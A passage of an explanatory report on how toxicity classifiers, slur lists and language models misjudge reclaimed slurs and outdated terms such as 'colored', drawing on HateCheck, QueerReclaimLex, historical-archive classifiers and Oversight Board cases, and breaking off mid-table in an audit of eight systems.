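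Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score with a cut-off of 50%. It flagged 66% of the hateful posts that used slurs but correctly passed only 28% of the reclaimed ones. Results for the reclaimed posts varied by word. Perspective flagged all 19 posts with the n-word and all 32 with the two forms of the f-slur, but it passed 12 of the 15 posts with "queer" and 11 of the 15 with the b-word.

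HateCheck also offers good evidence that training data causes these differences. The researchers built two classifiers from the same language model, BERT, and trained each on one of the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had examined:

| Reclaimed word | Posts | Passed, trained on first collection | Passed, trained on second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 19 | 17 | 0 |
| F-slur (both forms) | 32 | 0 | 2 |
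| "Queer" | 15 | 0 | 11 |
| B-word | 15 | 15 | 14 |

The two classifiers had the same design, so their different results on the n-word and "queer" must come mainly from the training tweets and their labels. One likely reason is that the first collection had a separate label for offensive tweets, which Röttger and colleagues counted as not hateful. If annotators had put most tweets containing the n-word under that label, the classifier would have learned not to flag them as hateful.

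SiftNinja, a commercial filter, did even worse. It caught only 9% of the hateful posts in HateCheck but flagged every reclaimed slur except the b-word. A system can therefore miss most abuse and still remove nearly everything that members of a targeted group say with a reclaimed word.

The researchers wrote the posts themselves and chose cases with a clear answer, so the percentages don't estimate how often Perspective made mistakes on real websites. The posts also had no surrounding conversation. Such posts are more useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses than for showing that it is reliable.

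For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues collected tweets in which people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles had used slurs in ways that seemed friendly or neutral. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight words, including "queer" and the f-slur. They called the result QueerReclaimLex.

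Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the completed posts, with two assigned to each. They rated whether a post would be harmful if a member of the group had written it, and again if an outsider had. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by a member and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider.

A classifier that receives only the text must give both versions the same score. It will therefore be wrong about one of the two speakers on roughly two-thirds of these posts, whatever its design or threshold.

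Agreement between the annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for outsiders. Chance and colleagues found much lower agreement among members of reclaiming communities. The instructions probably account for some of the difference. Dorn and colleagues counted nine acts as harmful only when an outsider committed them, such as using a slur pejoratively, and two as harmful no matter who committed them. That definition also accounts for part of the gap between 15.5% and 82.4%. The researchers also removed 88 cases in which one annotator considered the post harmful and the other did not.

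Perspective and the open-source toxicity classifier Detoxify flagged too many posts by in-group authors and too few by outsiders. Each caught fewer than half of the outsiders' posts that annotators considered harmful. In 464 posts, the wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, for example by saying "some of us". Only 8% of Perspective's flags on those posts were correct, and 4% of Detoxify's.

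Those last figures probably make the classifiers look worse than they are. Few of the 464 posts were harmful, so even at a modest false-alarm rate, false alarms would outnumber correct flags. The researchers also picked tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic, which made the test harder than a random sample would have been.

Dorn and colleagues also asked three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral, to score the posts. When the prompt gave no information about the author, the models' scores depended far more on the particular slur than the annotators' judgments did, with the choice of slur explaining at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores and 5% or less in the annotators' judgments. Stating the author's identity and adding worked examples with reasons raised Llama 2's F1 for in-group posts from 0.31 to 0.53. All three models are now old, and newer ones would need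 to be tested separately.

### The end of Perspective

Much of this evidence concerns Perspective, which Jigsaw is closing at the end of 2026. Perspective API's notice cites lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers users no direct help in moving to another. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that had used or studied it.

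The closure doesn't make the past results wrong, but nobody will be able to repeat them. Repeating them was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite researchers who rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. HateCheck's 28% therefore describes Perspective only as it was in December 2020. Unless someone tests the service again before it closes, nobody will be able to establish whether it later became better at recognising reclaimed slurs.

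Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers can compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. But the archive can't score new sentences. AlgorithmWatch found differences in scores by changing one word in a sentence and scoring it again, which won't be possible once the service ends.

Perspective's errors may outlast it in other models. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and they warn in its documentation that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Developers of language models have also used Perspective to remove "toxic" text from their training data. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this removes a disproportionate amount of African American English, LGBTQ+ content and reclaimed language, so models trained on the rest see fewer examples of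 how people use reclaimed words among themselves.

### Has anyone tested "colored"?

There seems to be no published test of how a classifier scores "colored". The word is missing from the identity terms that Dixon and colleagues plotted and from the 46 terms that Van Dorpe and colleagues used. The reclaimed-slur tests in HateCheck and QueerReclaimLex don't include it either.

Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, hosts a copy of a list called "CMU bad words" that includes "color", "colored" and "coloured", as well as "black", "american", "german" and "church". A filter that blocked every word on the list would catch all five example sentences, even the one from Cape Town, and also a question about what color to paint a kitchen. The copy contains no advice on using the list, and its existence isn't evidence that any platform removes posts for containing "colored".

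Careless word lists seem to reach commercial products. In *Questionable defaults for profanity filter*, a customer of the chat-software company Sendbird complained that the default block list included "canadian", "gay", "jewish" and "google". This is one customer's account, and the quoted terms don't include "colored". IFTAS, a trust-and-safety organisation that indexes published word lists, advises caution with word filters in any language.

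Researchers at the University of Sheffield use a more careful design to detect abuse in tweets. They list slurs, offensive words and "sensitive markers" separately and apply rules to combinations of them. An outdated term would fit best among the sensitive markers, where it could add to other signs of abuse but wouldn't be enough to flag a post by itself.

Evidence from other terms supports only a cautious guess about how classifiers treat "colored". "Black" was barely more common in toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall, perhaps because people also use it for cars and coffee. "Colored" has everyday uses too, which should keep its toxicity score down. But most people who mean no harm have stopped using "colored" for Black people, so hostile writers may account for a larger share of its racial uses now than in 1950, even though the word's meaning hasn't changed. If so, "colored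 people" would score higher than "colored" alone, but nobody has measured by how much.

In AlgorithmWatch's tests, Perspective gave high scores to derogatory names for Roma people but not to "Roma", the accepted name. The tests don't show where an outdated name would fall between them.

Researchers could easily test this directly by putting "colored", "Negro", "Black" and "African American" into the same set of friendly, neutral and hostile sentences and comparing the scores. The sentences should include quotations and names of organisations, since those are the acceptable uses a moderator is most likely to see.

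### Weakening the association

The most direct remedy is to add acceptable examples. In the worked example, adding 500 acceptable comments containing "colored" would bring the total to 600, of which 60, or 10%, would be abusive. That is about the same as the rate for comments in general. A's score would drop from 75% to 18%, so the classifier would leave it up.

D would also drop to 18%. The classifier had flagged it only because of "colored" and "people", so the correction removes the false positive but creates a false negative. To flag D again at a threshold of 0.7, the classifier would have to learn that phrases such as "don't want" and "on this street" are together about ten times as common in abusive comments as in acceptable ones. That requires hostile examples containing such phrases, and the correction adds only acceptable examples.

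Dixon and colleagues tried this remedy on their Wikipedia classifier. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms, assuming that article text is rarely toxic. Of the 1,000 passages they checked, 99.5% were acceptable. They matched the additions to the existing comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length. For comparison, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages.

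They tested all three versions on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, in which only the identity term varied within each pattern. Their main measure adds up how far the false positive rate for each term is from the overall rate, so a lower total means more equal treatment:

| Training data | Spread of false positives | Spread of false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.1 | 36.7 |
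| With random passages | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| With balanced passages | 52.9 | 30.7 |

The random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the choice of examples rather than the extra text. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. But the right-hand column measures only how evenly the classifier missed abuse across terms. That column would be unchanged if the classifier had missed more abuse about every group by the same amount, so the experiment doesn't rule out the kind of loss that happens with D.

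Adding Wikipedia articles would also only partly fix the problem with "colored". They would supply many sentences about the NAACP and segregation signs, but few in which people describe their own family or quote a neighbour's insult.

Another method changes how much each existing comment counts in training. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* treats the imbalance as a sampling error and corrects it with weights, without new data. In the worked example, each of the 60 abusive comments with "colored" could count as one-sixth of a comment and each of the 40 acceptable ones as 2.25. The weighted totals would be 10 and 90, which again brings the rate to 10%. In tests on three datasets, weighting reduced bias about as well as methods that alter the data. However, it relies more heavily on the same 40 acceptable comments and gives less weight to the abusive ones, which could have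 taught the classifier what an attack looks like.

Developers can also limit the influence of chosen words directly. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) describes a method that restricts how much identity terms contribute to a toxicity score, so that sentences differing only in the group they name should get similar scores. A simple version penalizes large weights during training. In a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, training without the penalty would give "colored" a weight of 2.6, the natural logarithm of 13.5. With the penalty, training balances fitting the labels against keeping weights small, so it settles on a smaller weight. If the penalty halves the weight to 1.3, the scores for A and D drop from 75% to about 45%, and the classifier misses D again.

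The penalty suits an outdated term better than a slur. "Colored" is never what makes a sentence an attack, so a good classifier should rarely need to rely on it. But a slur may be the only evidence in a two-word insult, and putting it on the penalised list will make the classifier miss some of those insults. Leaving slurs off the list avoids these misses but does nothing for reclaimed uses. Röttger and colleagues suggest training on more examples of reclaimed slurs, but warn that extra data can introduce new biases.

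Developers who use any of these methods need to test the classifier on hostile sentences such as D as well as harmless ones such as A. A lower false positive rate for a group term could mean that the classifier has become better at recognising attacks, or only that it has stopped reacting to the word.

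## When the word and the system come from different periods

A classifier learns the associations words had when people wrote its training posts, and a slur list reflects usage when staff last revised it. "Colored" was standard in American newspapers in 1890 and dated by 1960, and a friendly writer today would rarely use it for a person. A system built on text from one of these periods can easily misjudge text from another.

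A word and a moderation system can come from different periods in three ways. A modern classifier may process old newspapers, a classifier trained on old newspapers may process today's news, or a slur list may lag behind current usage. Fixing one problem can make another worse. Training a classifier to treat "colored" as harmless would reduce wrongly flagged text in an archive from 1890, but it would also cause the classifier to miss the word when someone uses it as a taunt today.

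### Modern classifiers in an archive

In the earlier worked example, a classifier trained on modern comments gave "colored" alone a score of 60%. Suppose a library runs the same classifier on 1,000 newspaper passages from around 1900 that contain the word, and 100 of them are hostile. If no other word affects the score, every passage scores 60%, so a threshold of 50% flags all 1,000, including the 900 that aren't hostile.

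A threshold of 70% would leave all these passages up, but adding the word "people" raises a passage's score to 75%, so the library would still lose "The colored people of this city will hold a picnic." A historian who averaged the scores to measure how hostile the passages were would get 60%, six times the true figure.

The library could correct the scores if it knew how often passages with "colored" in the archive are hostile. The odds that such a passage is hostile are 1.5 to 1 in the modern comments and 1 to 9 in the archive, so the odds in the archive are 13.5 times lower. Dividing the modern odds for "colored people", 3 to 1, by 13.5 gives a corrected score of about 18%. A passage would need a modern score of about 97% to have a 70% chance of being hostile in the archive.

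This correction assumes that all other words were as good a sign of hostility in 1900 as they are now, which is doubtful. "People" often followed "colored" in polite prose. Somebody also has to read a sample of old passages to find the 10%.

Real classifiers have made stranger mistakes with old text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted to screen Common Corpus before developers trained language models on it. They ran an existing toxicity classifier on part of this huge public-domain collection, which is mostly books and periodicals from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.99 to a Bible passage about what the Israelites may eat, and 0.97 to a French text about church bells that was full of capital letters and characters garbled by scanning software. It also gave 0.99 to a newspaper report of a drunken man who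 cut his mother's throat, although the report didn't approve of the crime.

Arnett and colleagues suggest that archaic wording may explain the Bible passage's score. Individual words could also have contributed, since the passage forbids cooking "a kid in his mother's milk" and "kid" may have mostly meant a child in a modern classifier's training text. Scoring a modern translation of the same verses would help separate these explanations. The French text's score is also hard to explain, because the text's language, capitals and scanning errors could each have raised it.

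The researchers chose these three examples from among the highest scores, so the examples don't show how often the classifier fails on old text. None contains "colored" or a similar outdated term. But they show that old text can get a very high score without any group term in it, so removing "colored" from a list of suspicious words would not be enough to make a modern classifier safe for an archive.

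### What scanning does to a word

*Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The study didn't test a toxicity classifier, although Arnett and colleagues cite it as evidence that toxicity classifiers do badly on historical text and that scanning errors make them less accurate.

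Borenstein and colleagues trained embeddings on about 5.9 million sentences from English-language newspapers of the colonial Caribbean. The scanning software had misread many words, for example by taking the old long "s" for an "f". The researchers listed 110 frequent misspellings and checked whether the correct word was among the five nearest neighbours of each. The best method that kept words whole passed this test for 64% of the misspellings, but a method that split words into fragments passed for only 37% to 41%. The fragment method gave more consistent results from one run to the next, so the researchers had to trade consistency against tolerance of scanning errors.

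These results still matter for moderation, but only indirectly. If the software turns "colored" into "oolored", a word list will miss it, and a classifier may not connect it with anything in its training data. The same study also found an error unrelated to spelling. A keyword method for identifying the people in the newspapers got about 80% of a checked sample right, but many of the supposed women it found were ships, which writers of the time called "she".

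### Two million labels from fifteen passages

Arnett and colleagues responded to the failures by building their own classifier, Celadon, for old and badly scanned text. It gives each passage five separate scores: for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, and for violence. Each score runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the passage mentions a stereotype or violence objectively, without promoting it.
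- 1: it implies a biased belief or hints at violence.
- 2: it clearly expresses a biased belief, but not very aggressively.
- 3: it openly promotes hatred, violence or the superiority of one group.

The human annotators disregarded slurs and other offensive terms when they scored a passage, because the researchers wanted a classifier that would detect bias in what a passage said without reacting too strongly to particular words. This suits outdated terms well. One newspaper item mentions that a "Chinaman" crossed a river with a vegetable wagon. The annotators scored it 0, noting that people now consider the term outdated and offensive but that the item expressed no harmful idea about Chinese people. By the same reasoning, a sentence that names the NAACP should get 0, while "We don't want colored people on this street" should get at least 2.

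The rule is riskier for slurs. One political column in the sample contains the n-word, and the annotators gave it 3 for race because the rest of the column discussed keeping a Black candidate out of office. An annotator who followed the rule would have nothing to score in a short notice that called a man by a slur and said nothing else about him.

Arnett and colleagues report only 15 human-labelled passages, although their appendix prints 17, all from American newspapers. They compared three language models with these labels, chose Llama 3.1 as the closest match, and used the same labels to refine its instructions. Llama then labelled two million passages in nine languages.

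Testing a model on 15 passages is enough to reject one that makes obvious mistakes, but not to establish that a model makes few. Even if Llama had matched the human scores on all 15, and the passages had been a random sample, its true error rate could still be as high as about 18% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 360,000 wrongly labelled passages out of two million. The actual sample is even weaker evidence, because it wasn't random, covered only one language and was also used to tune the instructions.

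The human labels also contain mistakes. The comment about "Chinaman" appears again under three passages that don't contain the word, including one about hot weather in Japan. A passage about labour in the South gets 2 for race, although the annotators explain that it describes the situation "in an objective way", which is the definition of 0. In the appendix, a news item about "drunken Indians" in a grocery store has a human score of 0 for bias about origin, but in a later comparison with the language models the human score is 2.

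In that comparison, Llama scored the grocery-store item 3 for race, while the human annotators scored it 0. Llama's score may well have been more accurate, since the item calls the men "infuriated" and "red men" and the annotators themselves described the portrayal as derogatory. But if the human scores are unreliable, a model's agreement with them is weak evidence that the model is right.

Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon on about 640,000 of Llama's labels and tested it on another 133,000. It matched Llama's race score 95% of the time. However, 93% of the passages in the training data had a race score of 0, so a classifier that always answered 0 would probably have done almost as well. On a measure that accounts for how rare the higher scores are, Celadon scored 73%. Both figures measure agreement with Llama, so when Celadon repeated one of Llama's mistakes, it was counted as correct.

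Arnett and colleagues say they couldn't afford to have people check all the labels, but a much smaller check would still help. If people read 300 randomly chosen passages and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 1%. Researchers would need to repeat this for each language and include extra high-scoring passages, which are rare and matter most.

### Polite prose

A modern classifier can also make the opposite mistake and miss racism that is politely worded. In an invented example, an editorial from 1900 reads, "It is no unkindness to observe that Providence has fitted one race to govern and the other to serve." The sentence is courteous and contains no insult, threat or slur. A classifier trained on rude modern comments might not flag it, though it argues for racial hierarchy more seriously than most online insults do.

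A milder real example comes from the human-labelled passages. A chatty newspaper item about the Osage, a Native American nation, says their social register is "considerably diluted with Indian blood" and calls them a vanishing race because they are marrying outsiders. The annotators gave it 3 for racial bias. Arnett and colleagues print only false alarms from the older classifier, so their examples don't show how often it would miss prose like this.

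Celadon's scale is better suited to such writing because a passage can get 3 for promoting the superiority of one group, however politely it does so. But the researchers partly undo this advantage by adding up the five scores and treating a total of 7 or more as toxic. An editorial that scores 3 for race and 0 for everything else counts as only mildly toxic and gets a content warning. If it scores 2 for race and 0 for everything else, it gets no warning. A lurid crime story could reach 7 with moderate scores in several categories.

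An archive can keep outdated language instead of removing it. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that a Harvard team and Boston Public Library made from 1.47 million scans of newspapers published between 1795 and 1930. They left the language as they found it and attached a general notice to warn readers that some of the material may be outdated, offensive or harmful, and that the library's own catalogue descriptions can also contain outdated terms.

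The dataset marks passages that contain historical terms for race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship. Cargnelutti and colleagues call this matching "naive" and warn against using it to judge what a passage is like. They intend it to help readers find material and count terms. A historian looking for Black schools in 1900 can search for "colored" without the system treating each result as an offence. But a single notice covers more than a million scans, so readers can't use it to distinguish a page reporting a lynching from one describing a picnic.

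### Old news as training data

The opposite mismatch appears when a system trained on old text is applied to new text. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues, 2025) examines a classifier trained on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The classifier labels news stories by topic, not by whether they are abusive. One of its topics is "blacks", a label the newspaper's staff had put on 22,332 articles. The researchers write that the label sounds antiquated and "othering" to readers now, meaning that it sets the people it names apart.

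The researchers used four sets of articles: 5,000 that the newspaper had labelled "blacks", 5,000 that it had not, 437 published by Black news outlets in April 2023, and 8,163 from national outlets in the same month. From each set they took 20 articles that scored above 0.2, the level at which their research tool displays a label. They then estimated how much each word contributed to the score using LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an article and records how the score changes.

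"Racial" and "racism" pushed the score up, as did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". No terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people or LGBTQ+ people were among the influential words, although this may only reflect which articles the small samples contained. Among articles above the 0.2 threshold, those from Black outlets had the lowest scores of the four sets, meaning the classifier was less confident about them. The highest-scoring stories in the *Times* and the national outlets were often about police, juries and lawsuits, while those from Black outlets covered a wider range of subjects.

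Bhargava and colleagues then chose recent stories on which they expected the classifier to fail:

| Story | Score for "blacks" | What seems to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| CNN on anti-Asian hate during the pandemic | 0.04 | Classifier treated it as health news |
| Fox News on the same subject | 0.35 | The word "racism" |
| Three stories on Black Lives Matter | 0.65 to 0.77 | The word "Black" |
| Fox News on Black Lives Matter fundraising | 0.02 | Mostly used the abbreviation "BLM" |

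The classifier put a story about hatred of Asian people under "blacks" because, in its training articles, "racism" usually came up in stories about Black Americans. No better label was available, because the classifier covered only the 600 most common topics and the Asian-related ones weren't among them. "BLM" came into use after the last training article, so the classifier had no examples of it to learn from.

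The scores illustrate these problems but don't measure how common they are, because the researchers hand-picked stories in which they suspected errors. The fundraising story might also have scored low because it was about money, which they could have checked by spelling out "Black Lives Matter" and rescoring it. Savage (2025) wrote in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* that the classifier entirely missed stories that used only "BLM", but the table includes only one such story.

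A moderation classifier trained on text from the same years could fail in similar ways, missing newer insults or flagging an ordinary mention of "queer studies" because "queer" was mostly an insult in its training data. Renaming the "blacks" label would make the tool less jarring to use, but the classifier would still connect "racism" with one group.

A gap of even a few years between training data and new posts can lower a classifier's performance. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, cite earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers lost more than 10% to 15% of their macro F1 when researchers tested them on posts written long after the training data. A single score for a whole test set can hide such a decline. *Hatevolution* (2025) proposes tracking F1 year by year instead, and does this for 20 language models.

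### Words that gain a second meaning

Franzese and colleagues built a list of words that acquired an insulting meaning while keeping an ordinary one. "Snowflake" still refers to the weather, for example, and "pansy" to a flower. They started with more than 20,000 entries from existing lists of offensive words and compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. The final list has 19 words, each with separate definitions for its neutral and derogatory meanings.

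Language models tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive, so the researchers couldn't just ask one which words had changed. In one step, they hid the word and showed a model only its dictionary definitions. In another, they asked two of Google's Gemini models to judge the remaining words as an early twentieth-century linguist and then as a modern one. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words they picked, so the researchers pooled ten runs from each model, kept the words that both models had picked, and checked those by hand.

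All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources. Newspaper editors printed few open insults, and most of the modern posts came from extremist forums, so a word that had moved the other way would have been hard to find. The result therefore isn't evidence that reclamation is rare.

"Colored" isn't on the list, possibly because the researchers excluded any word that appeared more than 100,000 times in their sources. It would also fit the list poorly, because it lost favour as a name for people without gaining a new meaning. A dictionary that separates insulting meanings from neutral ones can help with "snowflake", but for "colored" it would also need to record when the word stopped being polite.

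### Slur lists that fall behind

A slur list usually stores even less information than a dictionary. If it gives only the word and the market, the software can't check whether the evidence behind an entry is still current. The Kenyan case from the start of the report shows how quickly an entry can go out of date.

"Tugeges" comes from a Kikuyu word for staring in puzzlement. Its singular, "kagege", describes someone so confused that they gape at the world. The Oversight Board traces its recent history:

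| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | During the general elections, people widely use the word for Kikuyu voters who supposedly vote without thinking |
| September 2023 | Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission says it has no plans to ban the word as hate speech |
| January 2024 | Meta adds it to the slur list for Swahili markets |
| June 2024 | The commission warns people not to use it for supporters of other parties, calling it hurtful and dehumanising |
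| February 2025 | Meta's software removes the comment about Gachagua's supporters and puts a strike on the user's account |
| June 2025 | The Board questions Meta about the listing |
| July 2025 | Meta takes the word off the list, restores the comment and cancels the strike |
| December 2025 | The Board publishes its decision that the removal was wrong |

The Board accepts that the word might have met Meta's definition of a slur during the 2022 elections, but says the listing was arguably wrong even in January 2024. By then people were starting to use the word for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity, yet Meta kept it on the list for another eighteen months.

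Meta had reasons to be careful. Violence after an earlier election had killed about 1,200 people, and ethnic hate speech had helped cause it. The commission's warning in June 2024 also shows that the word could still hurt people. But the commission never put "tugeges" in its own lexicon of hate speech, and unlike Meta's automatic removal, a warning leaves people free to use a word in political argument.

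Routine audits didn't correct the entry during those eighteen months, although at least one should have taken place if Meta kept to its yearly schedule for Swahili. Meta told the Board that how often it audits depends on its resources, including regional expertise. By the time the 2025 audit began in July, Meta had already removed the word because the Board had asked about it, and few disputed words will get that much attention.

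The Oversight Board recommended letting users change a post before Meta penalises them. In its February 2026 reply, Meta pointed to existing measures, including a short course that lets users erase a first strike. More than 80% of those who started the course over three months in 2025 finished it. The course may help people who broke a rule by accident, but the Kenyan user had nothing to learn from it because the mistake was in Meta's list.

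A list can also be out of date because it leaves a word out. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) concerns "murzyn", a Polish word for a Black person. A far-right political alliance used it in a Facebook meme before the 2024 European elections to suggest that the prime minister was bringing Black migrants into the country. Ten users reported the post, but Meta left it up, and people viewed it about 170,000 times.

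Meta considered listing "murzyn" as a slur in 2023 but decided against it, partly because it judged the word historically neutral and partly because similar words might lead to wrongful removals. The Polish Language Council had advised in 2020 that the word was archaic and pejorative and that people shouldn't use it in public. A majority of the Board called it a slur and told Meta to remove the post, reasoning that "contemporary understandings of the term matter". A minority replied that Meta's definition requires a slur to inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion, and that a word can be offensive without doing so.

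This dispute resembles the one about "colored", since the minority in effect treats "murzyn" as an outdated term. But the two words have different histories. The Board's experts said that "murzyn" once meant a slave and that Polish proverbs use it to suggest that Black people are inferior or unclean, whereas Black Americans chose "colored" for their own organisations. Listing "murzyn" would therefore be a poor argument for listing "colored". The majority also said that Meta's rules would have allowed the same post without the word, so the whole decision depended on one disputed term.

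In June 2025, Meta was still assessing whether to list "murzyn", according to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a page the company updates as cases progress. Meta also promised to consult outside groups earlier in its annual audits and said it runs extra audits around elections and crises. Consultation would probably have helped in both Kenya and Poland, since Kenyan groups could have described the newer use of "tugeges" and Black Poles could have described the effect of "murzyn".

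A platform could also give each disputed entry an expiry date, so that the word leaves the list unless staff renew it with recent examples. This would have forced Meta to look at "tugeges" again. An understaffed team might let a real slur lapse, so the platform could switch expired entries from automatic removal to human review instead of dropping them at once.

### The writer's date and the reader's

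It is reasonable to judge a text by the norms of its own date, because writers choose words for the readers they have, and a writer in 1900 could not have known the norms of 2026. But a Black reader who comes across "colored" on a library's website today may find it painful, even if the writer meant to be polite.

A system can't judge an old text well using only the norms of its period or only those of today. Suppose a newspaper of 1900 carries a notice that "the colored school opens on Monday" and an editorial arguing that colored children need no school. Many of its white readers would have found both acceptable, so a system that used only the norms of 1900 would pass the editorial. Many readers today would dislike the wording of both, so a system that reacted only to today's dislike of "colored" would flag the notice.

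The date should settle what the words meant, but not whether the argument was acceptable. In 1900 "colored" was an ordinary name in both texts, so the word counts against neither, but the editorial still proposes to keep children out of school because of their race. Present-day readers matter more in deciding how to display a text. For example, a library can put a warning on the editorial but not on the notice.

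Someone who reposts an old editorial under a news story about school funding, without a date or comment, may be making its argument again, so a moderator should judge the post by how the person is using the text today. Without the date, a system may not recognise the text as old.

Posts that have stayed online for years are harder to judge. According to the Board, Meta applies its current rules to all content on its platforms, however old. That makes sense for readers, who see old posts alongside new ones. It is less fair to someone who wrote a post in 2015 if Meta adds a word from that post to its slur list ten years later. Meta could hide such a post without putting a strike on the account, because the writer couldn't have followed a rule that didn't exist yet.

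## Do language models make the same mistakes?

A language model has much more background knowledge than a slur list or a classifier. Its training text probably includes accounts of how the NAACP got its name, arguments about who may say the n-word, and explanations of what "Coloured" means in Cape Town. An operator can also give it the platform's rules in plain language. It could still misjudge these words if developers filtered out text that shows how people use them, if later training made it avoid certain words altogether, or if the rules are too vague to apply.

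### Background knowledge and written rules

Queer slang is a good test of background knowledge because many of the terms also have ordinary meanings. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected sentences containing more than 500 slang terms, such as "mother" and "read", from film subtitles, Reddit posts and podcasts, and tested how well several OpenAI models could identify the sentences that used the slang meaning. GPT-5 Mini did best, with an F1 of 0.78 against the researchers' labels. It scored below 0.7 on 23% of the terms, but a word list could not have separated the meanings at all.

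Written rules can help too, as the tests by Majumdar and colleagues showed. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) reports a large gain on a related task, recognising defamation offences under German law. GPT-5.5's macro F1 rose from 0.44, when the prompt gave only the title of each offence, to 0.72 with more explicit instructions and similar examples. The instructions and examples changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the rules alone. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, reached 0.74 after training on labelled cases.

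### What filtering removes

Developers usually clean web text before training a language model on it. In 2019, Google researchers built a large collection of web pages called C4 and discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The filter removed hate speech, but it also removed pages where gay men used a listed word to joke with each other or a historian quoted one.

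Some later collections used classifiers instead of word lists. The builders of Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), used a toxicity classifier trained on comments from a public Jigsaw competition. Veloso and colleagues ran this classifier on 3,405 sentences of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. It scored about 266 of them (7.81%) above 0.5. HateBERT, which had also done badly on counterspeech in the tests by Gligorić and colleagues, scored 31.16% above 0.5.

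The highest-scoring sentences contained reclaimed slurs, but some drag slang without any slur, such as "throw shade", scored just as high. Without a rate for ordinary informal sentences, the 7.81% doesn't show how much the slang itself raised the scores. That percentage also depends on the 0.5 threshold, which may not be the one Dolma's builders used.

The researchers then gave a small language model, OLMo-1B, extra training on the harmless sentences. Afterwards, it showed less bias against every group in a standard test of anti-queer bias. Harmless examples can therefore change what a small model associates with a group, but the experiment didn't test whether the model also became better at moderation.

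Filtering training data may leave a model with more text about a word than examples of its use. An encyclopedia article on reclamation would pass most toxicity filters, but the conversations it describes might not. A model trained on the remaining text could explain reclamation accurately and still misread a reclaimed slur in conversation.

### Safety training and vague rules

After this first stage, developers train models to give answers that human raters or other models approve of. If answers containing slurs get poor ratings whatever the context, a model may learn to avoid the words even when they aren't used as insults, which is the same mistake the classifier makes. Outsiders can rarely check for this because they don't have the ratings.

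In *Would it stay up?*, Karg applied nine platforms' hate-speech rules to a set of test statements using CoPE, a model that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a text violates a written policy. CoPE made mistakes with short, broadly worded rules. Snapchat's rule covers content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds such as religion or immigration status. CoPE classified criticism of immigration policy as a violation, with up to 79% confidence, because the rule gave it little basis for separating criticism of a policy from an attack on people. A rule against "offensive terms for racial groups" could lead to the same kind of error with the NAACP's name.

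More detailed rules don't always solve the problem. In a bachelor's thesis, Dragomir (2026), in *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, gave two small models seven definitions of hate speech and tested them on the HateCheck posts. Perspective had passed only 28% of the reclaimed slurs in that set. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Definition in the prompt | Reclaimed slurs passed | Quotations condemning hate passed | Hateful slurs flagged |
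|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38% | 3% | 95% |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 40% | 11% | 98% |
| Based on Meta's policy | 52% | 16% | 92% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 65% | 34% | 85% |

The definition based on Meta's policy includes exceptions for people who condemn hate speech, report it or refer to themselves, but the model still flagged 84% of the posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. With the Reddit-based definition, the model passed far more harmless posts but also missed more hateful slurs. It misjudged the same 25 of the 81 posts with reclaimed slurs under all seven definitions.

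The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did better with quotations but passed at most 47% of them. Both are small models from 2024, so their results are better evidence about cheap moderation systems than about the best ones.

### An audit of eight systems

*Policy Over Purpose*, an audit published in November 2026, tests language models on reclaimed slurs. It compares four general-purpose models with four moderation systems and uses Perspective as a baseline. Its 300 texts come from the dataset in which members of the targeted groups annotated uses of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word.

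The systems give different kinds of output, so the researchers converted everything into one of two labels, "reclaimed" or "derogatory":

| System | Output | Counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat | A label with a written reason | The label "derogatory" |
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | Normally scores, but the audit reports labels and reasons | The label "derogatory" |
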